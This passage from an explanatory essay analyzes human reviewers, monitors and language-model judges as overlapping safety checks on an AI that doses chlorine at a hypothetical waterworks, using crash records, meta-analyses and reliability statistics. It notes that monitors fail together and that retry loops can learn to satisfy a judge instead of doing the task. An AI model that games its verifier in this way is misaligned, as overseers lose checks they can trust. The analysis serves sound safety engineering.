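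The car had a faster protection, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it in automated mode. Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming that the sensors worked ideally and the driver did nothing. The emergency brake would have engaged 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision in 17 cases and reducing the speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

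The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The records suggest that the problem was not limited to one employee. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode without a reprimand and had received a reward for her performance. Uber's infrequent checks of cabin video had already found 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year.

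### Why a better model can make its reviewer worse

The NTSB cites research showing that people detect a machine's failures less often when the failures are rare. A model that makes fewer mistakes gives its reviewer less practice at finding them and more reason to trust it. According to slides from a lecture hosted by NASA, greater automation brings more benefit when the system works but more trouble when it fails, because the person has lost track of the situation.

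Whether the plant becomes less safe depends on how far the model's error rate falls and how far the reviewers' miss rate rises. If the waterworks installs a model that issues one hazardous command in 100,000, the yearly total falls from 53 to about 5. If the reviewers' miss rate then rises from 20 to 73 percent, as the search game might suggest, about 4 hazardous commands get through each year instead of 10 or 11. The plant is safer, but the reviewers, on the same salaries, now stop only one or two hazardous commands a year instead of 42.

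A smaller improvement could make things worse. If the new model halves the number of hazardous commands to 26 and the miss rate rises to 50 percent, 13 get through, which is more than before. A miss rate of 20 percent can rise at most fivefold, to 100 percent, so a model that is more than five times safer always reduces the total. With a smaller improvement, the result depends on how much the miss rate rises as hazardous commands become rarer. That rise could be steep, since players in the game missed 8 percent of the more common items and 73 percent of the ultra-rare ones.

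Managers may also respond to a good record by reducing review. About five months before the Tempe crash, Uber went from two people per car to one. A new tablet had simplified the second person's job of recording unusual events, and using one person per car allowed the company to run more cars. According to the NTSB, this gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a colleague who might have noticed the hazard, or whose presence would have reminded the operator to watch the road.

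Bainbridge argues that the most successful automated systems may require the greatest investment in training, because people rarely need to intervene and no longer get practice from their daily work.

### Do people and AI decide better together?

Experiments on vigilance and complacency show how review can fail, but not whether adding a person improves decisions overall. The largest attempt to answer that question, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well AI performed alone, and how well the two performed together. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as the waterworks' reviewer does.

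The combination did clearly better than people alone, but worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The table gives the second comparison in Hedges' g, which measures a difference in units of standard deviation. A negative number means the combination did worse.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
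| Creating content | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

Two tasks from the same group of researchers illustrate the last two rows. In the first, identifying birds in pictures, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In the second, detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right only 55 percent of the time, and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, human review will tend to become less useful as models become better than their reviewers at the task.

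The waterworks may still be right to keep its reviewers. Most of these experiments measured something like average accuracy, which treats all errors alike. Reviewers who catch 42 hazardous commands a year but wrongly reject 5,255 sound ones lower the share of correct decisions from 99.99 to about 99 percent, so by that measure the plant is better off without them. But if a wrong rejection only keeps the old dose for another minute, preventing 42 hazardous doses matters far more than avoiding the wrong rejections. If wrong rejections are dangerous, the reviewers could do more harm than good.

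The experiments also differ from plant work in how often the AI was wrong. An AI that is right 73 percent of the time is wrong in about one case in four, so the people checking it had frequent errors to catch. The results are weak evidence of how well people catch an error that appears once a month.

The negative result may not apply generally. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reexamined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most gave people little chance to learn. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Only 10 papers included conditions in which participants found out the correct answer after each case.

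With such feedback, the combination tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (−0.17). Neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its output, with a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. This may be why Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall benefit from explanations. Berger and colleagues note that none of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so something else about those studies could account for the difference.

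If the pattern is real, it is a problem for a reviewer who reads a well-written reason for every dose and rarely learns whether the dose was right. Berger and colleagues also point out that late or noisy feedback hinders learning. At a waterworks, a slightly wrong dose may leave no clear trace.

### When review works

The best argument for human review is that people know things nobody thought to write into a rule. The doubled dose based on last week's log entry breaks no fixed limit, but a reviewer who signed for this week's delivery of full-strength chlorine knows that the entry is out of date. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which opens with Bainbridge's paper, criticizes specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with technology, for tending to treat variability in human behavior as a defect to control or eliminate. It argues that this variability is indispensable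 and that few of the specialists' own solutions would work without it.

The Tempe records partly support this view. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times with software that could not anticipate pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and their training included exercises involving them. Some of those encounters probably ended safely because the operator braked. These interventions leave much less of a record than crashes do, so accident reports make human supervision look worse than it is.

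Review works best when the person has information that the model lacks. At the waterworks, that information could come from a chlorine gauge wired directly to the reviewer's desk, or from a phone call to the person who wrote the log entry. A summary written by the model provides no independent information, and a reviewer who relies on it may repeat the model's mistake. Bainbridge mentions a similar suggestion that control rooms show the most important readings on directly wired displays and use software for the details.

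What a reviewer can catch also depends on how much time they have. The engineers who checked Claude's Mars drives could run the commands through a virtual rover before sending them, because the real one could wait. A reviewer with 60 seconds can at best compare a few numbers. According to the NASA slides, making the automation's workings visible can help people respond to its failures, because it keeps them aware of the situation. A display of the flow, the current dose and the proposed dose over the past day would do this better than a paragraph of justification.

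Reviewers also do better with practice and supervision, though the evidence for this is less direct. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand briefly each shift, or having them practice on a simulator if manual control is unrealistic. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. The NTSB judged that the second operator and the camera began to address the problems it had found, but had no data on how many errors they prevented.

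A plant can also test its reviewers by adding known bad commands to the queue, blocking them before they reach the pump, and telling the reviewer the answer immediately afterwards. At one test per 100 commands, a reviewer would see about five in a shift and get the prompt feedback that Berger and colleagues consider important. The plant could then measure how often reviewers miss the kinds of error it included. Bainbridge warns against artificially increasing the computer's failures to keep operators alert, because they will stop trusting the system. Telling reviewers which commands were tests should reduce this problem.

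Reducing the number of approvals may help most. Suppose that only one command in 200 changes the chlorine dose by more than a tenth, and that this group includes nine out of ten hazardous commands. If the plant sends only these commands for review, the reviewers see about seven a day instead of 1,440. Nearly 2 percent of them are hazardous, and players of the search game found 92 percent of targets that appeared at that rate. Reviewers who did as well would miss about 4 hazardous commands a year. Another 5 would reach the pump unreviewed because they changed the dose too little to qualify. The total of 9 is slightly better than the 10 or 11 in the original example, and much better than the 38 that would get through if reviewers saw every command and performed as the players did with ultra-rare items.

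## Do several imperfect checks together remove the risk?

At the waterworks, 100 of every million commands are hazardous. The monitor misses 10 percent of them, so 10 remain. If the reviewer then misses 20 percent of those, 2 hazardous commands per million reach the pump, or about one a year. The reviewer alone would let through 10 or 11 a year. A third check with a 20 percent miss rate would reduce the total to about one every five years. The number of hazardous commands never reaches zero, but a few mediocre checks seem able to make it very small.

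Multiplying the miss rates is accurate only if the reviewer does as well on the commands the monitor missed as on hazardous commands in general. If the reviewer misses all of those commands too, all 10 per million get through, or about five a year, whereas none get through if the reviewer catches them all. Both outcomes are compatible with miss rates of 10 and 20 percent, so the plant can't work out its risk from those rates alone.

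It also needs the correlation ρ between the misses. For miss rates m₁ and m₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the formula

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ · √(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂)).

They apply it to pairs of language models that judge false claims, but it holds for any two checks. At the waterworks, the right-hand side comes to 0.02 + 0.12ρ:

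| Correlation ρ | Hazardous commands both miss | Per million commands | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2 | 1.1 |
| 0.17 | 4% | 4 | 2.1 |
| 0.36 | 6.3% | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.67 (the maximum for these miss rates) | 10% | 10 | 5.3 |

### Failures with a shared cause

In a common-cause failure, several protections fail at once from one shared cause. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists vibration, contaminants and miscalibration as typical causes. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adds that such a failure also requires a coupling mechanism, which lets the cause reach several components. If a technician calibrates two chlorine probes with the same faulty reference solution, the solution is the cause and the shared procedure is the coupling mechanism.

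The beta-factor method assigns a share β of each component's failures to common causes and treats the rest as independent. For two identical components that each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p at 1 percent and β at zero, both components fail in 1 case out of 10,000. With β at 10 percent, both fail in about 11 cases out of 10,000, almost entirely because of the first term. If each component then failed a tenth as often, joint failures would become only about ten times rarer, instead of 100 times rarer as they would with β at zero. An annex to IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, has a checklist for choosing β, but according to *Typical Common Cause?* some engineers habitually enter 2 percent.

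Engineers developed the method for hardware, and Shorthill and colleagues adapted it to software in digital control systems. Two copies of an ordinary program give the same output for the same input, so if one misses a hazardous dose, the other does too, and β is 1.

The outdated log entry at the waterworks is a common cause of failure if the model, the monitor and the reviewer all rely on the log. Suppose that such entries lie behind 5 of every 100 hazardous commands, and that both checks miss all 5. Even if the checks' other misses are independent and their overall miss rates stay at 10 and 20 percent, 5.8 hazardous commands per million get through instead of 2. A third check like the reviewer would reduce this to 5.1. Adding more checks can't bring the number below 5 while they all rely on the same log.

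### Programs written by different people

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the programs' outputs by vote. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write the decision software for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

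Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

The students had made the same mistakes in the same difficult places. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero but not 180 degrees. The common faults appeared in programs from both universities, so a shared teacher does not explain them. Knight and Leveson stress that they studied one small problem, and that their result shows only that a system with multiple versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that multiple versions are useless.

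In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written programs. They used five coding systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the first 200 tests. In the million-test run, two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected. They trace many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought their own specification was not to blame.

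Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million tests. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have fallen below 1.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies learn from overlapping text, which is another reason they can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models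 that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time.

A panel of models therefore contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges with an average error correlation r as

k / (1 + (k − 1) · r).

Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine models count as only about 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number of similar models would count as only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these items are ambiguous, because the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed. Kohli's analysis suggests that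 some items being hard for all the models explains only a small part of the gap between nine votes and 2.2.

A panel does not always beat its best member. The best of Kohli's judges did as well as the whole panel or better. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product data, found that 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 votes but still did better together than any one of them.

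Instead of using a vote, a plant can let any single check block a command. Either check at the waterworks can do this, so a hazardous command passes only if every check misses it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent. Predictions based on the correlations between pairs of models gave only 2.1 to 2.3 percent, so checking the models in pairs would have made the group look safer than it was. The 5.2 percent figure is a rough estimate because it rests on 17 problems.

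Other evidence is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, overlapped by an average of only 16 percent on research tasks and 21 percent on coding tasks. These figures alone can't show whether the judges fail independently, because the overlap expected from independent judges depends on how often each is wrong. If overlap means shared errors as a fraction of all errors either judge makes, two independent judges would overlap by about 5 percent if each were wrong 10 percent of the time, and by about 18 percent if each were wrong 30 percent of the time.

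### Checking the model's own account

A reviewer who reads the model's explanation instead of the instruments depends on the model for the facts. A second reviewer who reads the same explanation guards against a lapse of attention. But if the explanation includes a false claim, such as that the chlorine solution is weak, both reviewers can reason correctly from it and reach the same wrong conclusion.

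Models that check their own answers have a similar problem. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly small models on questions about medical images. When the models checked their own wrong answers, they accepted 71 percent of them. The models also checked each other's wrong answers, and a model's odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had made the error itself.

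When the models answered the question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they still gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79 percent of the time. A narrower question worked better. The model first identified a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then looked for that detail without knowing which answer it supported, and finally decided based on what it saw. With this method, it accepted wrong answers less often, by 14.6 percentage points, than with the best method that only hid the answer. At the waterworks, the equivalent is to ask the reviewer what strength is printed on this week's delivery note instead of whether the dose looks right.

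### Models as judges of plans

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) reports a test in which GPT-4 wrote plans for rearranging blocks and then judged them itself. After each rejection it tried again, for up to 15 rounds per problem. Of the 100 final plans, 55 were valid, compared with 40 when GPT-4 had one attempt and no judge, and 88 when a conventional program did the checking. GPT-4 had accepted 38 of the 45 invalid final plans.

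Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, still use 38 out of 45 as their example of a judge's false-acceptance rate, but this is a poor estimate of how often the judge accepts a bad plan it sees for the first time. The process stopped as soon as the judge approved a plan, while a correct rejection led to another attempt, so the final plans include most of the judge's wrong acceptances and few of its correct rejections. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), a GPT-4 judge accepted 64 of 345 invalid plans (19 percent) for the same kind of puzzle. On a disguised version of the puzzle, it accepted only 2 of 397 invalid plans but also rejected 100 of 103 valid ones.

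GPT-4 is several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. But the effect of repeated attempts applies to any judge that sometimes accepts a bad plan.

### How many attempts are safe?

Soh and Lim, who proved the barriers for robot policies, also analyze a planner that proposes a plan, submits it to a verifier and tries again after each rejection. Suppose the planner has at most q attempts, and the verifier accepts any bad plan with probability at most e. Then

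P(the planner ends with a bad plan) ≤ q · e.

An attempt does harm only if the plan is bad and the verifier accepts it. The probability of this is at most e per attempt, so the total risk is at most e times the number of attempts. With e at 0.1 percent and 15 attempts, the risk is at most 1.5 percent. With e at 19 percent, the bound passes 100 percent at the sixth attempt and no longer guarantees anything.

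The planner may also run out of attempts and produce no plan. If proposal j is valid with probability ρⱼ, and the verifier accepts a valid plan with probability at least c, then

P(no plan) ≤ (1 − cρ₁)(1 − cρ₂) … (1 − cρ_q).

Extra attempts make this outcome less likely but raise the upper bound on the risk of accepting a bad plan, so they are worthwhile only if valid proposals arrive soon enough. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is valid on a hard task, and the verifier accepts every valid plan and one in every 1,000 bad plans. If the planner keeps guessing, about half of the plans that pass are bad. If feedback from each rejection doubles the chance that the next proposal is valid, that chance reaches 100 percent by the eleventh attempt, and the risk of accepting a bad plan is at most 1.1 percent.

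Soh and Lim prove that this difference grows with the length of the task. If the chance of a valid plan starts out exponentially small and improves only slowly, the planner needs exponentially many attempts. If that chance instead grows by a constant factor with each attempt, the number of attempts needed is roughly proportional to the task's length. They suggest using each failure to rule out many similar plans at once.

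Repeated attempts are especially risky when the model has a false belief, because feedback about the dose doesn't correct the log. Suppose the waterworks lets the model resubmit a rejected dose, up to five attempts in all. As long as the model relies on the outdated entry, all five proposals are hazardous. If the monitor has an independent 10 percent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 41 percent. Handing the decision to an operator or a simple fallback controller after the first rejection would keep that chance at 10 percent.

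The bound also requires e to hold at every attempt, regardless of earlier attempts. A planner that learns from rejections may learn what the verifier overlooks. After months of running automatic improvement loops, Wahi (2026) reports in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that retries can converge on satisfying the judge instead of doing the task. Wahi's remedy is to let mechanical checks overrule a model's approval, but never the reverse.

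### Can a plant make its checks independent?

A plant can remove some of the causes of correlated misses. The waterworks could connect a second chlorine probe of a different type directly to the monitor, and have the monitor estimate the solution's strength from the effect of earlier doses. If these changes reduced the hazardous commands that both checks miss for a shared reason from 5 in 100 to 1 in 200, the total would fall from 5.8 to 2.4 per million, close to the 2 per million expected if the checks were independent.

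Changing the source of information is probably more effective than changing the brand of model. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using two methods to read the models' judgments from their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other method, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Accuracy mattered more than pairing across families. At the waterworks, the same drop in correlation would reduce the hazardous commands that get through from 6.3 to 5.1 per million, whereas halving the monitor's miss rate without changing the correlation would reduce them to 4.1 per million.

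Even when checks use different information, that information can come from the same source. In *PerceptTwin* (2026), a language model judges a robot's plan by looking at a simulation before and after the plan runs. It doesn't see the planner's reasoning, so the planner's explanation can't mislead it. But the simulation is a reconstruction of the scene, and if it leaves out a glass on the table, the judge can't see the glass either.

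Knight and Leveson recommend the approach of hardware designers, who look for ways several components could fail together and change the design to prevent them, rather than relying on chance to make the components different. For the waterworks, this means listing every sensor, log, model, network and person that each check depends on, and examining anything that more than one check depends on.

A test can then measure what remains. The plant could run the monitor on 1,000 invented hazardous commands, with the pump disconnected, and collect the 100 or so that it misses. It could then add these to the reviewers' queue as test commands, which would take about a week at one test per 100 commands. If the reviewers miss 20 of the 100, the true miss rate for such commands is probably between 13 and 29 percent, and the plant has good evidence that the reviewers catch most of what the monitor misses.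 If they miss 70, the plant should stop multiplying the two checks' miss rates. The result covers only the kinds of error considered by the test's designers, who may overlook the same errors as the checks.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models about a statement and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they have certainly made the same error. The method can't detect cases where both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, and models trained to be consistent make most of their shared errors this way.

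Directly measuring how often two checks fail together becomes impractical when each check almost never fails. If each misses one hazardous command in 10,000 and they fail independently, both will miss the same command once in 100 million, and confirming this would take hundreds of millions of test commands. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to simply assume it. Without further evidence about how the checks fail together, the plant can rely only on the miss rate of a single check, one in 10,000.

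## What does a small error rate amount to, and can testing show that it is small enough?

If the waterworks' monitor and reviewers miss hazardous commands independently, 2 of every million commands are hazardous and still reach the pump. Call this chance p. The chance that n commands in a row all avoid such an error is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one hazardous dose) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 525,600 commands a year, the expected number of hazardous doses at the plant is about 1.05 a year, and the chance of at least one is 65 percent. Over ten years, the chance is more than 99.99 percent. A company that ran the same system at 1,000 plants should expect almost three hazardous doses a day.

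The formula assumes that each command has the same chance of being hazardous, regardless of the commands before it. Hallucinations can break this assumption. For example, an outdated log entry may lead to the same wrong dose every minute until someone corrects the entry. If hazardous doses always came in runs of five, the plant would still average 1.05 a year, but the chance of at least one in a given year would be only 19 percent.

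### Comparison with safety integrity levels

Engineers usually state such risks per hour. At 60 commands an hour, 2 hazardous doses per million commands come to about 1.2 per 10,000 hours. The IEC 61508 standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), which limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives the limits for functions that work continuously or that a plant needs at least once a year. The table's last two columns apply each level's upper limit to the waterworks.

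| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Hazardous doses per command | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 6 million | 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 60 million | 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 600 million | 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 6 billion | 11,400 years |

The rate at the waterworks exceeds even the SIL 1 limit by a factor of 12. This comparison assumes that nothing else stops the command, such as a fixed limit on the pump or an operator who sees the chlorine level rise and closes a valve. A low enough rate would not by itself qualify the plant for a SIL, because the standard also sets requirements for hardware, software and working procedures. According to Lundteigen, some industries consider SIL 4 unrealistic, while railway signaling relies on it for many functions.

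### The rule of three

If a plant has a hazardous dose every year, its owners will soon notice. Low rates are harder to establish because a good system may not fail at all during a test. The owners then need to know how high the true rate could still be.

If the rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e⁻ⁿᵖ. Statisticians commonly rule out any rate that would make the clean record less than 5 percent likely. Setting e⁻ⁿᵖ to 0.05 gives np = ln 20, which is very nearly 3. So n trials without a failure support the claim

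p < 3/n

with 95 percent confidence. This "rule of three" does not mean that p has a 95 percent chance of being below 3/n. It means that a system with a rate of 3/n or more would have had at most a 5 percent chance of such a clean record.

The waterworks would need 1.5 million commands without a hazardous dose, almost three years' worth, to support a rate below 2 per million. A system that only just meets its limit will usually fail this test. A system has a 90 percent chance of passing only if its true rate is about 28 times lower than the limit. Testers can count a failure and continue with the same system, but one failure raises the 3 in the rule to about 4.7.

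The rule also applies to hours of operation. Showing that a system has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, takes 3 million hours without such a failure, or about 342 years on one machine. For one failure per billion hours, the strict end of SIL 4, it takes 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508 that requires the same 3 million hours for SIL 1 and 3 billion for SIL 4.

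### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that systems on civil aircraft have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini consider the requirement reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems, but they see no way to show that complex software meets it before years of service.

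In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that waiting for a single failure in testing would take more than a million years on one computer and 114 years on 10,000 computers.

Finding and fixing faults during the test doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to 0.08 percent as programmers removed its first bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and the last alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Frequent faults show up first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed, total testing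 time grew almost twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied similar statistics to driverless cars. In 2013, American road traffic had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that their rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

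Showing an improvement takes longer. If the cars were 20 percent safer than people, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years, to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating it. If they were only 5 percent safer, they would need 215 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the clean test for injuries takes only 3.9 million miles, or two months. Plant operators can similarly learn a lot from minor dosing errors, but those errors may not have the same causes as the dangerous ones.

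### Why a new model or site weakens the evidence

A failure-free record applies only to the system and conditions that produced it. Daniels and Tudor argue that after any change to the software, the count of failure-free operation must start again, unless engineers can explain why the change does not affect the earlier results. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is because a fix can introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how much worse than the original it might be.

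This is a serious problem for language models, because developers replace them often and an update can change the model's behavior everywhere at once. If the waterworks gets a new model every six months, it never has more than six months of evidence about the one in use. Six months without an error on one machine support only the claim that the error rate is below about 7 per 10,000 hours, and that limit is higher than the rate in the running example.

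The plant can preserve some evidence by replaying recorded inputs through the new model. Suppose the new model gives the same command as the old one in all 525,600 situations from the past year. By the rule of three, the two models could still differ in almost 6 situations per million, three times the plant's original rate of hazardous doses.

Moving a model to another site can also change the rate. If the operators at a second waterworks leave outdated entries in the log ten times as often, that plant could have ten times as many hazardous commands.

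Even if the model and site stay the same, the next input may differ from all earlier ones. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that mishandles February 29. If it started on March 1, 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of February 28, 2020, and failed the next day. They also describe a counter that returns to zero after 65,535 steps. At one command a minute, this fault would appear after about 45 days. In both cases, the chance of failure is not constant, so the rule of three does not apply.

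### Pooling evidence from many plants

Operating hours accumulate faster across a fleet than on a single machine. If 1,000 waterworks use the same model, they complete 3 million hours in 125 days. Operators of driverless cars pool their miles in the same way. But testing against a limit of one failure per billion hours would still take the 1,000 plants 342 years.

The result bounds the fleet's average rate, provided that the plants use the same version, the test conditions match later use, and someone notices and reports every failure. Individual plants can still exceed a limit that the average meets. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 plants each have 50 hazardous doses per million hours and the rest have none. The fleet then averages 0.5 per million hours, which is below a limit of one per million hours, but those ten plants are at 50 times the limit.

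Many short runs can also miss faults that one long run would reveal. A 125-day run does not cover a full year of weather, and it cannot show what happens once a plant's log has grown for two years.

Testing in service also exposes people to the risk that the test is supposed to measure. If the true rate is one dangerous failure per million hours, the fleet will have three such failures on average during its 3 million hours. A plant can avoid this risk by running the model without connecting it to the pump and comparing its commands with those of the existing controller. But the model's commands then don't affect the process, so errors that build up through feedback may not appear.

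### Simulation

Tests can run much faster in simulation than in a real plant. For a limit of one failure per million hours, the waterworks needs 180 million simulated commands without a hazardous dose. If the model takes three seconds per command, the test would take 17 years on one copy of the model but about six days on 1,000 copies. Butler and Finelli accepted that this approach could establish very low failure rates for slow systems, though they thought few real-time systems would qualify. They added that checking whether an answer is right can take longer than producing it.

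In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their 1993 paper and agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. Confidence then depends on whether testers can trust the simulator and the program that judges the results.

A simulation can bound the failure rate in the simulated world. The bound applies to the real plant only if the simulator produces situations about as often as they occur in the plant, and the judging program detects hazardous doses. Suppose the simulator leaves out a kind of situation that accounts for one in a million real commands, and the model orders a hazardous dose in one out of ten of those cases. However long the simulation runs, it will miss these errors, which add 6 hazardous doses per million hours, six times the limit the test appeared to establish.

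Testers can save time by simulating mainly the dangerous situations. In the running example, a log entry or reading could mislead the model on only one command in 1,000. Testing only those cases reduces the 180 million runs to 180,000. But plant staff then have to know how often such cases occur, and that the model is safe in all the others.

### Evidence from before the test

Owners rarely begin a test knowing nothing about the system. Bayesian statistics lets them combine what they already believe with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini describe the earlier beliefs by two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

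((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

Suppose a system has run without failure for a time t₀. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, the chance that it will run without failure for a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). After one year without failure, the chance of a second is therefore 50 percent, and the chance of ten more is about 9 percent.

Stronger prior beliefs give stronger conclusions, but the test then contributes little. With a = 1, the system has an even chance of lasting another b + t₀ hours. An engineer who wants this figure to be a million hours, and can test for only 1,000, must already believe before the test that the system has an even chance of lasting 999,000 hours. The method shows what someone with those beliefs should conclude from the test, but it supports a claim about the plant only if the beliefs rest on good evidence.

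A developer's earlier products could provide some evidence. If its last n systems all met their safety requirements, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will do so at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next system still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing to meet its requirements. The calculation assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones, which is doubtful for language models, since some newer models did worse than older ones in tests by Tong and colleagues.

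Daniels and Tudor think that careful development provides better evidence than failure statistics. The aviation software standard DO-178C assigns no failure rates to software. They report that in almost 30 years under this standard and its predecessor, no airliner in passenger service was lost because such software failed to meet its written requirements. Several accidents, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, happened when software correctly followed unsafe requirements. This approach is hard to apply to a language model because engineers cannot trace each requirement to a piece of code that carries it out. Littlewood and Strigini also object that good practice does not by itself guarantee a particular failure rate.

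### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts a margin of error around a model's answer. The waterworks could use it as follows:

1. Collect 999 past situations in which experts have worked out the right dose.
2. Let the model choose a dose in each and record how far it is from the right one.
3. Take the largest of these 999 errors as the margin.
4. In a new situation, add the margin to the model's dose and subtract it, which gives a range.

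If the new situation is no different in kind from the other 999, the range contains the right dose with a probability of at least 999/1,000. The new situation's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the largest. If the range includes unsafe doses, the plant can ignore the model and use a simple fallback controller.

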